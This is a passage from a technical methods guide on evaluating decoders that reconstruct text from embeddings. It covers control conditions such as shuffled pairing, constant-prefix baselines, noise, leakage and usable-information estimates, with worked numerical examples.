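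A real decoder never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so its shuffled loss is finite, but the size of that loss depends on how confident the decoder is. Two decoders with the same matched loss can have very different shuffled losses if one spreads its probability more widely. The shuffled gap is therefore good evidence that the decoder depends on the embedding, but a poor measure of how much information the decoder gets from it.

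### From Shannon information to usable information

Mutual information is also the wrong measure. An encoder computes embeddings deterministically, so if no two texts share an embedding, a decoder with unlimited computing power could recover the text by embedding every possible text and finding the match. The conditional entropy H(X | E) is then zero, and the embedding contains all the information in the text. This holds for the best encoder available and, in general, for one with random weights, so mutual information doesn't distinguish them.

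The vector also has plenty of room. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) calculate that 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each could hold 32,768 bits, enough to specify about 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. By this standard, every embedding of a short text is nearly perfect, so the standard doesn't measure what a search engine or a decoder could do with the embedding.

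Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encrypted messages to illustrate the problem. Intercepted messages have high mutual information with the sender's plans, because unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to a reader who can't break the cipher. Decrypting them adds no Shannon information, but it makes the information usable.

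Their definition restricts the reader to a family V of predictors. For text embeddings, V can be the set of all decoders that result from choosing different weights for the mapping, with the language model fixed. Then

H_V(X | E) = the lowest average loss per text that a decoder in V can reach with the embedding

H_V(X | ∅) = the lowest that a decoder in V can reach without it

I_V(E → X) = H_V(X | ∅) − H_V(X | E)

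The last quantity is the usable information. It equals the mutual information if V contains every possible function. For a smaller family, it depends on the family as well as on the embedding, so the same embeddings can have different amounts of usable information for a linear mapping and for one with a hidden layer. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a vector that stores something in a highly nonlinear form can have high Shannon information and low usable information.

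Santoso and colleagues give a small example in which rescaling alone changes the prediction error. A linear predictor, with a fixed penalty on large coefficients, estimates a quantity from a vector of two numbers. The numbers are rescaled so that their variances change from 1.8 and 0.2 to 1.2 and 0.8. Any such rescaling is easy to undo, so it leaves the Shannon information unchanged. The prediction error nevertheless fell from 0.69 to 0.31 when the quantity depended on the second number, and rose from 0.13 to 0.21 when it depended on the first.

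#### The right baseline includes a constant prefix

The definition includes a condition that is important for decoders with a frozen language model, which Xu and colleagues call optional ignorance. For any prediction that a member of V can make from some input, V must also contain a member that makes the same prediction for every input and when there is no input. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that models fine-tuned without any frozen parameters meet the definition, which leaves open whether a decoder with a frozen language model does.

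A linear mapping We + b meets this condition. When W is zero, the language model receives the same prefix b for every text, and b can be any prefix. The "no embedding" baseline in the definition is therefore the frozen language model with the best constant prefix, not the language model alone. If C is the loss of this baseline and M comes from the best mapping in the family, the usable information per token is C − M. A prefix that conveys only the style of the corpus adds nothing to this measure, because C already includes the benefit of the style.

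S and U set upper limits on C. Each shuffled embedding produces a fixed prefix unrelated to the text it precedes, so S is an average over many such prefixes. The best constant prefix must do at least as well as that average, so C is no higher than S. In practice, it should also do at least as well as no prefix, so C should be no higher than U. The smaller of S − M and U − M is therefore an upper limit on C − M, and a researcher who has only the three standard losses should report it as one.

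Imperfect training can also bias the estimate in either direction. If the mapping falls short of the best one, M is too high and the estimate understates the usable information. If the constant prefix is badly trained, C is too high and the estimate overstates it, so the baseline needs as much tuning as the decoder.

#### Estimating it from a test set

Usable information is much easier to estimate than Shannon information. Xu and colleagues prove that the error from using a finite sample is small if the log probabilities are bounded and the family of predictors has limited complexity. This error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. By contrast, one common estimator of Shannon information uses the same kind of contrastive formula that trains text encoders, and it cannot return more than log N for a batch of N examples. With a batch of 1,000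 texts, the estimate cannot exceed 6.9 nats, whatever the embeddings contain.

The quantity can also be computed for a single text, as the difference between the two losses on that text. The average is never negative for the best predictors in V, but the value for one text can be. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) explains that a negative value means the model would have predicted better by ignoring its input. A decoder with a good average may still predict a group of texts worse with the embedding than without it, perhaps texts on a topic that is rare in the training corpus. Listing the texts with the lowest values is an easy way to find them.

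Because the result depends on the family, comparing encoders requires the same kind of decoder for each. The *Generative Embedding Benchmark* tests how well a language model can answer questions about an image from its embedding. Li and colleagues trained a separate decoder for every encoder but kept the design, the data and the amount of training the same. The decoders answered better with the right embeddings than with shuffled embeddings, vectors of zeros or the question alone.

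### Two invented decoders

Suppose two decoders use the same frozen language model and the same test texts, each 20 tokens long. The table gives their losses in nats per token, with perplexities in brackets.

| Decoder | Unconditioned (U) | Matched (M) | Shuffled (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 (33) | 2.0 (7.4) | 4.5 (90) |
| B | 3.5 (33) | 2.9 (18) | 2.9 (18) |

Decoder A gains 1.5 nats per token over the unconditioned baseline, or 30 nats (43 bits) per text. It gives the average text a probability about ten trillion times higher than the language model does alone. It is still far from reproducing the text, since 40 of the original 70 nats of uncertainty remain. With the wrong embedding, A does worse than with none, by 1 nat per token. The gap between shuffled and matched embeddings is 50 nats per text, or 72 bits, of which 20 nats are the penalty for relying on a wrong vector.

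Decoder B also improves on the unconditioned baseline, by 0.6 nats per token or 17 bits per text, and its perplexity falls by almost half. But it does exactly as well when given the embedding of another text. Its mapping has learned a constant prefix that makes the language model write in the style of the corpus, so its output doesn't depend on the text it is supposed to describe. Without the test on another text's embedding, a paper could present B's improvement over the baseline as a success.

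The figure for A can also be corrected using B. Both decoders use the same language model and corpus, so B's loss of 2.9 shows what a constant prefix can achieve. If no constant prefix can do better, A gets 0.9 nats per token from the embedding, which is 18 nats or 26 bits per text, and the other 17 of its 43 bits come from style.

Brinner and Zarrieß's results for summaries of methodology fall between these two cases. Their perplexities convert to losses of U = 4.54, S = 2.80 and M = 1.69, so at most 1.1 of the 2.9 nats gained per token can be specific to the abstract. That is still a large effect, since perplexity with the right embedding is a third of what it is with a wrong one.

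The three losses can fall into seven patterns. In the table, an equals sign means the difference is within sampling error, and the examples are in nats per token.

| Pattern | Example (M, S, U) | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| M < U < S | 2.0, 4.5, 3.5 | The decoder uses the embedding, and a wrong one does more harm than none. U − M may still include style. |
| M < S < U | 1.7, 2.8, 4.5 | The decoder uses the embedding, but much of U − M is style. S − M is the tighter upper limit. |
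| M = S < U | 2.9, 2.9, 3.5 | The decoder has learned only the style of the corpus. |
| M = S = U | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | The prefix has no effect on the predictions. |
| U < M = S | 3.9, 3.9, 3.5 | The prefix disrupts the language model and conveys nothing about the text. |
| U ≤ M < S | 3.6, 4.4, 3.5 | The predictions depend on the embedding, but the prefix does at least as much harm as good. The mapping probably needs more training. |
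| S < M | 3.0, 2.8, 3.5 | Something is probably wrong, such as texts and embeddings that are out of step in the data file. |

### Loss by token position

All these figures are averages over tokens, and the embedding does not help equally with every token. Castillo and colleagues use the chain rule of information theory to write the mutual information as a sum over positions:

I(X; E) = Σₜ I(Xₜ; E | X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁)

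Each term measures what the embedding adds about token t beyond what the preceding tokens provide. The first token has no preceding tokens, so only the prefix can help predict it. By the fifteenth token of a report on a council vote, the earlier words have made the subject clear, and the language model can predict much of the text without any embedding.

Perplexity is based on the average loss per token, so the measured effect of the embedding shrinks as texts get longer. Suppose an embedding lowers the decoder's total loss by 30 nats, all of them in the first 20 tokens. For a text of 20 tokens, the gain is 1.5 nats per token, and the perplexity falls by a factor of 4.5. For a text of 200 tokens, the gain is 0.15 nats per token, and the perplexity falls by only 14 percent. A researcher who saw only the second figure might conclude that the decoder barely uses the embedding.

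Plotting M, S and U separately for each token position is therefore useful. For decoder A, the plot might show a gain of 4 nats per token over the first five tokens, which account for 20 of the 30 nats, and about 0.7 nats for each of the remaining fifteen. The harm from a wrong embedding should also be greatest at the start, before the decoder has seen true words that contradict it. When texts differ in length, only the longer ones reach the late positions, so the curves there are noisier and describe a different set of texts.

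Bosc and Vincent (2020), in *Do sequence-to-sequence VAEs learn global features of sentences?*, used this method on variational autoencoders (VAEs), which train an encoder and a decoder together while limiting how much information passes between them. Splitting the loss by position showed that the vector passed to the decoder tended to store the first words of the sentence and its length, rather than the global features, such as topic or sentiment, that researchers had hoped it would capture. *Interpretable Sentence Representation with Variational Autoencoders and Attention* (2023) explains that some VAE decoders make little use of the vector, because a decoder that sees the previous words can become a good language model without it.

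A large gain at the start of a text may mean something different in a decoder for text embeddings than in a VAE. A VAE's encoder learns to store whatever helps its decoder, which can include the first words. A frozen text encoder was not trained to help the decoder. Its embedding may describe the topic of the whole text, which helps most at the start, where the decoder has few or no earlier words to predict from.

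The sum also counts each piece of information only once, at the first place where it helps. If a report mentions Lisbon in its first and last sentences, the embedding's information about Lisbon counts only at the first mention, because the language model can copy the name from the earlier text at the second. So a small gain in the late positions doesn't prove that the embedding lacks the content of the ending.

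### How many bits a single vector can add

Research on how much text a language model can recover from a single input vector also uses the difference between unconditioned and matched loss, in bits per text. Kuratov and colleagues call this difference information gain. They placed one trainable vector in front of a text, kept the language model frozen and adjusted the vector for up to 5,000 steps to make that text as probable as possible. *Memory Tokens* describes the same kind of search. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows.

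| Type of text | Longest text recovered, in tokens | Average gain, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 1,568 | 4,866 |
| Fan fiction published after October 2024 | 1,568 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 4,541 |

A text counted as recovered if the model predicted more than 99 percent of its tokens correctly under teacher forcing. The number of recovered tokens fell by half for random words, but the number of bits hardly changed. The vector supplies a roughly fixed amount of information, and the language model supplies the rest, which is very little for random words. This is a good reason to measure in bits, because the difference in loss isolates what the vector adds, whereas a count of recovered words also includes what the language model supplies. A much smaller model, Pythia-160M, gained only 396 bits on books. Kuratov and colleagues advise against comparing exact values between models with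 different vocabularies, but this difference is too large for vocabulary to explain.

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found a weakness in the 99 percent criterion. In one set of tests, three Llama models predicted about 99 percent of tokens correctly when they received the true preceding tokens, but reproduced less than 1 percent when they generated the text unaided. Nearly all the errors were in the first two tokens, so the unaided text started wrong and continued from there. Averaging accuracy over all positions had hidden the effect of these early errors. Their method starts with one token and adds the next only when the model can generate all the earlier ones perfectly. With Llama 3.1 8B it reached 1,438 tokens on average, and a gain of 4,391 bits.

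They also showed how much the result depends on the reader. They kept only the first layers of several language models, briefly trained each one to repair it, and repeated the search. A vector could hold 119 tokens with one layer of Qwen3-8B, 625 with eight layers, and 774 with all 36. The input vector had the same length each time, so the difference in usable information came from changing the family of readers.

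These numbers are far above the 26 or 43 bits of decoder A. A single prefix vector can convey thousands of bits to the language model, which suggests that the model's input is rarely the bottleneck. If a decoder for text embeddings obtains only a few dozen bits, the limit is more likely to be in the encoder or the mapping.

But the numbers describe vectors found by search, not text embeddings. The search uses the true text and can exploit any quirk of the language model that makes this text more probable. When Kuratov and colleagues repeated the search from different starting points, the vectors for the same text were often no more similar than vectors for different texts. They also found pairs of vectors that both reproduced a text perfectly, while the vector halfway between them did not. An encoder, by contrast, has to place texts with similar meanings close together, and it has no information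 about the language model that will later read its output.

The bits also don't necessarily represent meaning that the model can use for anything else. Tarasov and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a passage and multiple-choice questions about how it continues. Putting an optimised vector for the passage in front of it lowered accuracy from 62 to 41 percent. On a test that required written answers, the optimised vector lowered accuracy to almost zero, while a random vector in the same place did little damage. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions recovered when they blocked the model's access to the optimised vector in its first few layers. The vector forces the model to output certain words and interferes with its normal processing of the passage.

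Another of their experiments shows most clearly why a trained mapping must be tested on new texts. They built the vectors for 50 passages from one shared set of 256 directions, and trained the directions and each passage's own coefficients on those passages. The average gain was 2,566 bits. When they froze the directions and searched for new coefficients for 50 unseen passages, the gain fell to 36 bits, because the directions had adapted to the training passages. A mapping can adapt to its training texts in the same way. Decoder A's gain of 26 bits is small compared with 4,866, but its mapping had fixed weights and the texts were new, so the gain must have come from the embeddings.

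## Choosing and running the control conditions

A decoder can predict new texts well for reasons that have nothing to do with their embeddings. A control condition changes only what the decoder receives and measures how much of its performance remains. Each control tests a particular explanation for that performance, so a decoder may pass one control and fail another.

For text embeddings with a frozen language model, Brinner and Zarrieß report all three of the standard perplexities. After their work on invasion biology, they ran a smaller experiment with 15,000 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. With Llama 3 8B as the language model, the true summaries had these perplexities:

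| Kind of summary | Right embedding | Another abstract's embedding | No embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 6.28 | 25.20 | 30.08 |
| Methodology | 6.71 | 26.73 | 167.37 |
| Patient group | 7.39 | 39.44 | 111.86 |

The right embedding does best in every row, but the margin depends heavily on the control. For methodology, it lowers perplexity by a factor of 25 compared with no embedding and a factor of 4 compared with another abstract's embedding. Brinner and Zarrieß give no confidence intervals. They also didn't train a decoder without embeddings, which would have shown how much of the larger factor comes from the style of the summaries.

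### Shuffled pairing

In the shuffled condition, every test text is embedded as usual but scored with the embedding of another text. An ordinary random permutation can fail to do this, because on average it leaves one text with its own embedding, however large the test set. Putting the texts in random order and giving each one the embedding of the next, with the last taking the embedding of the first, avoids the problem. If several test texts come from one document, each must be scored with an embedding from a different document.

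A single shuffle can include a few unusually bad pairings whose very high losses move the average. Averaging each text's results over about ten random orders is better. For the 954 test abstracts in invasion biology, ten orders require scoring 9,540 pairs, compared with 909,162 for every possible mismatched pairing.

The shuffled vectors are real embeddings, so unfamiliar input can't explain a higher shuffled loss. But a decoder can easily pass this test by extracting only the topic. If the test set mixes politics, sport and cookery, such a decoder will predict a report on a council vote much better from the report's embedding than from a recipe's, even if it recovers no names or figures.

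**Harder shuffles.** A stricter shuffle takes the wrong embedding from a text of similar length on the same topic. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), which decodes a language model's internal vectors while the model processes filler such as dots, restricts its shuffle in a similar way. The decoding produces a list of 50 likely tokens, and a second language model uses the list to guess the answer to the original question. Its first guess was correct for 74.6 percent of 350 questions with the right list, but for 0.6 percent with the list from another question of the same type and with the same filler, so knowing the type of question barely helped.

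*Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) shows one way to control for length. It studies encoders that take their attention weights, which determine how much each word counts, from a language model. One control replaces each text's weights with those of a random text of the same length, or the nearest length available, and averages the results over three random draws.

Any other property that predicts the outcome should be controlled for in the same way. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains classifiers to predict whether transplanting an internal vector from a chain of reasoning will lead a language model to the right answer. Vectors from early in the chain succeed more often, so a classifier could do well by detecting only a vector's position. The control shuffles the success labels only among vectors from the same position and retrains the classifiers.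 All 50 main classifiers did better than their controls.

Decoder A, the invented example, has a matched loss of 2.0 nats per token and a shuffled loss of 4.5. If shuffling within topics gave a loss of 2.1, nearly all of A's dependence on the embedding would come from the topic. A loss of 3.5 would mean that A also uses content finer than the topic.

A hard shuffle can also be too hard if the topics are very narrow. When a text's partner is another report of the same football match, for example, the two embeddings may be almost identical, and even an excellent decoder will show little difference in loss. Reporting the average cosine similarity of the shuffled pairs reveals this problem. A plot of the loss difference against each pair's similarity is better, because it shows how close two texts must be before the decoder can't distinguish their embeddings.

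**Shuffling words tests sensitivity to word order.** A researcher can also scramble the words of a source text, embed the result and have the decoder predict the original. The vector still comes from the right words, so a small rise in loss doesn't mean that the decoder ignores its input. Encoders can get useful information from disordered text. *ReverseEOL* (2026) improves a text's embedding by adding a second one, computed from the text with its words in reverse order. Reversal worked better than random shuffling, and both worked better on whole words than on tokens, which may be parts of words.

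### Baselines without an embedding

"No embedding" can mean at least five things, and they can give very different losses.

The simplest option is to remove the prefix and score the text with the language model alone. This measures how predictable the text is without any cue about what kind of text it is. Llama's perplexity of 167 for medical methodology is probably due to the lack of a format cue as well as the missing content. Removing only part of the prefix can leave an input that never occurred in training, such as SemCSE-Multi's constant task vectors on their own.

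Another option is to keep the mapping and give it a vector of zeros. A linear mapping then outputs only its constants b. If the program first subtracts each coordinate's mean over the training set, zeros inserted after this step represent the average embedding, but zeros inserted before it become a vector that may not resemble any embedding.

The average embedding is a somewhat more natural choice, but the average of length-1 embeddings that point in different directions is much shorter than 1. Rescaling it to length 1 may produce something close to the embedding of a real text with specific content. With either zeros or the average, a high loss may mean only that the mapping has never trained on such an input.

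A learned constant prefix avoids these problems and is the baseline needed to measure usable information. Retraining the decoder with one fixed vector in place of every embedding produces this baseline. The number of prefix vectors, the training texts and the method of choosing the best version should stay the same. Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) did this for images in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*. They trained an image encoder to supply two prefix vectors to a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters, then trained a "blind" version on blacked-out images.

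The normal version answered 29.5 percent of questions about photographs correctly and the blind version 26.2 percent, though neither had trained on the task. When both received four worked examples first, the scores rose to 38.2 and 33.3 percent. The images therefore helped, but most of the performance came from the language model and the constant prefix.

If training also changes the language model, the baseline is a second copy fine-tuned without embeddings, and it needs as much training as the decoder.

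### Noise and untrained encoders

Replacing the embedding with random noise tests whether the decoder needs a real embedding or just any vector in that position. The noise should at least match the mean and variance of each coordinate of the real embeddings, and preferably the correlations between coordinates too. Without those correlations, the noise can be so unlike an embedding that this alone disrupts the language model.

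Vectors can affect a model's performance even when their content doesn't matter. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) examined three methods that place optimised vectors in a language model's input to improve its mathematical reasoning. Replacing all these vectors with random ones left the accuracy of one method at 82.87 percent on a set of maths problems. The other two lost between 1 and 1.5 percentage points.

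Noise can replace the embeddings at test time only, or in training as well. Jo and colleagues tried every combination in their study of EEG decoding. These are the BLEU-1 scores, which measure word overlap, for two of their language models when they had to write without the true preceding words:

| Language model | Trained on | Tested on EEG | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | EEG | 13.69 | 13.87 |
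| BART | Noise | 14.05 | 14.22 |
| T5 | EEG | 16.64 | 15.42 |
| T5 | Noise | 15.95 | 15.54 |

Comparing the results across a row shows whether a trained decoder responds to its input. BART trained on EEG scored no worse when tested on noise, so it was ignoring the recordings. Comparing the EEG-only result with the noise-only result shows whether real recordings helped. T5 scored slightly higher with EEG, but the gap shrank to 0.5 points on another combination of reading tasks (16.76 against 16.26), so it is weak evidence that T5 learned anything from the recordings.

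Another control replaces the real encoder with an untrained one, which has the same architecture but random weights and needs a newly trained mapping. If the decoder does much better with the real encoder, as it did for images with CLIP, then what the encoder learned in training matters. But random layers still compute a vector from the words, and a decoder may recover some of those words, so a good result with an untrained encoder doesn't prove that the decoder ignores its input.

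### Control tasks and training on wrong pairs

A flexible mapping might do well by memorising. The same concern arose earlier in research on probes, small classifiers that predict a property such as part of speech from a model's internal vectors. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and trained probes to predict these labels. The labels had no linguistic basis, so a probe could learn them only by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one.

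| Probe | Real task | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer gained 0.1 points on the real task and more than 21 on the meaningless one. Shrinking it to 10 units barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the usual way to restrain probes, but it didn't reliably improve selectivity. These results are a reason to try a linear mapping or a narrow hidden layer in a decoder before a wide one.

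The closest equivalent for a decoder is to train a new mapping from scratch on wrong pairs, where each training text is matched with another text's embedding and the pairing stays fixed. If the pairing changed on every pass through the data, the mapping would have no pairs to memorise and would learn little more than a constant prefix.

This result should be interpreted differently from Hewitt and Liang's. Their test sentences mostly contained words from the training set, so a memorised label was still useful. A decoder trained on wrong pairs has no memorised partner for a new text, so on the test set it should do no better than a constant prefix. A lower test loss would point to an error or to leakage. The decoder's loss on the training texts shows how much the mapping can memorise. If this loss falls far below that of a constant prefix, a low training loss for the real decoder is little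 evidence that it reads the embeddings.

A single random pairing may be unrepresentative, so the control needs to be repeated. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), which probes language models for geographical knowledge, permuted the targets and retrained ten times. It reports how far the real task's error falls below the average error of these controls.

A report should also state whether the control was tested on correct or swapped pairs. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) trained a small model to imitate AI agents and, as a control, swapped the vectors that represent the agents' written analyses. It kept the swap at test time, so each control was tested on the kind of data it had trained on. The control's validation loss was therefore not comparable with that of the real model, which had correct vectors. A comparison of how well two decoders read embeddings should test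 both on correct pairs.

Control tasks remain a standard baseline, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends caution when selectivity is low. But low selectivity doesn't always mean that a probe is bad. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompted language model used as a probe reached 74.48 percent on random part-of-speech labels. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The vectors contain each word's identity, which is enough to determine any fixed labelling of words, so success on random labels reflects the vectors as well as the probe.

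### Controls in the Generative Embedding Benchmark

The widest range of controls comes from Li and colleagues' Generative Embedding Benchmark for images. They give a decoder a written question and the embedding of an image, then score its answer. The test set has 900 questions, divided equally among natural images, text in photographs, and documents such as charts and forms. The decoder consists of a mapping with one hidden layer and a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Li and colleagues train both parts on about 738,000 conversations about images and keep the encoder frozen.

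The encoder receives only the image in one mode, and the image and question together in the other, called joint encoding. In both modes, the decoder receives the correct question as text.

| What the encoder sees | Condition | Score out of 100 | Gap to matched, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | Matched | 32.92 | |
| Image only | Trained on text alone | 21.96 | 10.96 (no interval given) |
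| Image only | Zero vector | 20.25 | 12.67 (9.90 to 15.42) |
| Image only | Another image's embedding | 21.13 | 11.79 (9.06 to 14.50) |
| Image and question | Matched | 65.56 | |
| Image and question | Wrong image | 22.63 | 42.93 (39.58 to 46.28) |
| Image and question | Blank image | 22.01 | 43.55 (40.17 to 46.87) |
| Image and question | Wrong question in the encoder | 25.60 | 39.96 (36.42 to 43.50) |

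In the first mode, two thirds of the score doesn't depend on the image. Some questions allow only "yes" or "no", so a decoder given the question can often guess the answer. The three controls agree, which makes the result more convincing because they have different weaknesses. The text-only model was trained separately, without vectors, whereas the zero and shuffled conditions use the original decoder.

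The two modes are not directly comparable in this table because the matched score of 32.92 comes from an encoder with 2 billion parameters and the score of 65.56 from one with 8 billion. With the larger encoder, joint encoding raised the score from 33.21 to 65.56.

Joint encoding also changes what a passed control means. In four trial cases, Li and colleagues gave the encoder one question and the decoder another, and the output followed the encoder's question each time. When the encoder's question was about a jersey number and the decoder's was about a colour, the output was "14". The embedding had apparently stored an answer, not a general description of the picture. The decoder does read the embedding in this mode, but the encoder has already done part of the question answering.

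Li and colleagues shuffled the embeddings by moving them one place within each batch. If two neighbouring questions concern the same image, the second still gets the right embedding, which would make the shuffled score too high. The effect can't be large here, because shuffled embeddings scored less than one point above zeros, but putting the images in random order would rule it out.

**Checking that the decoder is strong enough.** A poor matched score may be due to a weak decoder. Li and colleagues therefore compared ways of training the decoder before they built the final test set. They used an earlier collection of questions, whose scores are not comparable with those above. With the same embeddings, data and learning rate, the score rose from 37.96 with low-rank fine-tuning to 57.01 with full fine-tuning, as mentioned earlier. A researcher who had tried only low-rank fine-tuning could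 have wrongly attributed the 19-point difference to the encoder.

The amount of training data mattered as much. With the number of training steps fixed, the score rose from 30.68 with 25,000 different conversations to 48.17 with 200,000 and 57.01 with all of them, and it may not have levelled off. A larger language model made less difference. Increasing its size from 0.6 billion to 1.7 billion parameters raised the score on the final development set from 34.80 to 36.76.

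These results are a warning about decoders with frozen language models, which are even weaker in this respect. The task and the kind of data differ, so the results don't show that every such decoder would lose 19 points. The practical check is to train one stronger decoder, with its own text-only baseline, and see whether the decoder's advantage over that baseline is much larger.

### When the control removes the shortcut too

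In brain-to-text research, shuffling could have given false reassurance. In a widely used method, a neural network receives a three-second window of brain activity for each word a person hears, starting when the word begins. It then predicts all the words of a sentence together. In *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026) found that most of the benefit of predicting words together does not depend on brain activity.

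Most words last far less than three seconds, so neighbouring windows overlap and contain the same stretch of signal, shifted by the time between the two words. The network can infer from this shift how long each word lasted, which is a clue to the word's identity because "the" is usually much shorter than "yesterday".

To test this, they generated an artificial signal unrelated to the speech, cut windows from it at the true starting times, and trained the same network on these windows. The accuracies below are averages over the 50 most frequent words, weighted equally.

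| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Brain activity, words predicted together | 22.3% |
| Artificial signal, same overlap | 22.0% |
| Time between words only | 22.9% |
| Brain activity, each word predicted separately | 9.5% |
| Artificial signal, no overlap | 5.8% |

The artificial signal exposed the shortcut because it removed the brain activity but kept the timing. Giving each word a window from a random other place would have destroyed both, so accuracy would have dropped and the network would have appeared to depend on the brain. Jayalath and Parker Jones applied the same control to Brain2Qwerty, which decodes typed sentences, and found no such shortcut. Character accuracy fell from 34.9 percent to 6.8 percent, close to chance.

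They then built a decoder that treats each word separately and combines its predictions with a language model. They measured error rates on 100 short sentences that a patient might say, with five recordings for each word.

| Input to the language model's search | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Correct brain recordings | 36.6% |
| No brain recordings | 73.8% |
| Shuffled predictions from brain recordings | 88.3% |
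| Noise with the mean and variance of brain recordings | 97.1% |

The shuffled and noise conditions did worse than the language model alone because the program still relied on the wrong evidence. They confirm that the recordings matter, but the improvement over the language model is 37 percentage points, not 52 or 61. The no-recording condition also had considerable help from the same 92-word vocabulary, the same prompt about a hospital patient and the correct number of words in each sentence. Changing only the prompt, from a generic one to the hospital one, lowered the error rate with brain recordings from 55.2 to 36.6 percent.

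### Leakage in text decoders

A text decoder can have similar side channels. If the prompt contains a headline, the decoder can write a plausible article without reading much from the embedding, so the headline should appear in every condition, including the baseline without an embedding. The decoder also receives the true length if the program stops generation at the length of the original or uses more prefix vectors for longer texts. The true preceding words are another clue. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* points out that DeWave, an EEG decoder, relies on them in its evaluation, which reduces decoding to choosing one next word at a time.

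The most obvious leak is access to the source text, which a task's design can unintentionally give the decoder. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examines language models that describe the internal vectors of other models. On some tasks, the descriptions seemed to add nothing beyond what the describing model could get from the original input. Comparison with a baseline that receives the same input text but no vectors reveals this.

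Near-duplicates between the training and test sets are harder to notice, because a decoder that exploits them passes the shuffled control. Suppose a news agency report appears in the training set under one headline and in the test set under another. The matched loss is low because the right embedding leads the decoder to the memorised report, and the shuffled loss is high because a wrong embedding leads it elsewhere. A decoder that could read new content would show the same pattern.

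Duplicates need removing before training. Exact copies are easy to find by comparing texts while ignoring spacing and capitalization. Searching for long shared word sequences and for pairs with very similar embeddings helps find near-copies. In their benchmark, Li and colleagues kept all questions about one image on the same side of the split and compared images by content as well as by name. They also checked the 900 test questions against the decoder's training data and found nine possible matches, none of which was an identical file.

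An extra control replaces each test text's embedding with the most similar embedding from the training set. If the loss on the test text hardly rises, the decoder may be using only the embedding's approximate position. Splitting the results by how similar the two embeddings are shows whether the decoder's success depends on having similar texts in the training set.

The language model may have seen the test texts during its original training. If so, it can reproduce a famous passage when given a few of its actual words, with or without an embedding, or when the prefix carries only vague information about it. Testing on texts written after that training ended avoids this problem.

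### When the decoder ignores its vector

A decoder may fail the shuffled control because the embedding is uninformative or because the decoder hasn't learned to use it. Once the mapping has learned the corpus's style, it gets only a weak signal about what the embedding could add. If the matched and shuffled losses on the validation texts fall together during training and never separate, the mapping has learned only the style.

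A useful test before changing the method is to train on about a hundred texts and check whether the decoder can memorise them. If it can't, the likely causes are embeddings in the wrong order, prefix vectors much larger or smaller than ordinary token embeddings, or an unsuitable learning rate. Memorising these texts shows that information can pass through the mapping, but not that the decoder will work on new texts.

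Several changes can then make the embedding more useful in training:

- Start from a trained constant prefix, by using it as the constants b and keeping the initial weights W small. The style is then in place, and further improvement has to come from the embedding.
- Give the first tokens of each text more weight in the loss, since the preceding words help least there.
- Hide some of the preceding words during training. This makes the embedding more valuable, but a frozen language model may cope badly with the gaps.
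- Use more texts, or a stronger decoder with a matching text-only baseline.

A more direct remedy is to penalise the decoder for giving the true text a high probability when it receives the wrong embedding. This widens the gap between the matched and shuffled losses, but the gap is then no longer good evidence that the decoder reads the embedding, because the decoder can widen it by getting worse with wrong embeddings. The penalty has helped only if the matched loss is also lower than the loss with a constant prefix. With either remedy, the final perplexities should be computed on complete texts with the ordinary loss.

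A decoder can score well on average and still fail to read some content. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal vectors. Some of the training vectors came from models that used a secret word internally but avoided revealing it. Training on these vectors could leave the question-answering model with blind spots for particular concepts, when it should have made the model better at finding them. The shuffled gap of a text-embedding decoder should therefore be measured separately for the topics and kinds of detail that matter.

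### Intervals and repeated runs

Each test text has a loss in every condition, so the analysis should compare the conditions text by text. Some texts are hard whatever the decoder receives, and taking the difference for each text removes much of that variation. The bootstrap turns these differences into a confidence interval:

1. For each text, average the shuffled loss over the different shuffles and subtract the matched loss.
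2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the texts, with replacement, and compute the average difference.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the averages.

If several texts come from one document, each new sample should be drawn by document rather than by text. Related texts don't provide independent evidence, so sampling them separately would make the interval too narrow. The loss per token in each new sample should be the total loss divided by the total number of tokens, so that a short text doesn't count as much as a long one.

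The differences should be averaged in nats and converted to a perplexity ratio only at the end, because averaging the perplexities of individual texts would let a few very badly predicted ones dominate. For example, an average difference of 0.9 nats (interval 0.8 to 1.0) means that the wrong embedding multiplies perplexity by 2.46 (interval 2.23 to 2.72).

Pairing the scores narrows the interval around the gap between matched and shuffled embeddings. In the image-only mode of their benchmark, Li and colleagues found a gap of 11.79 points, with a paired interval of about 2.7 points on either side. Treating the two scores as independent would have widened the interval to about 4 points on either side.

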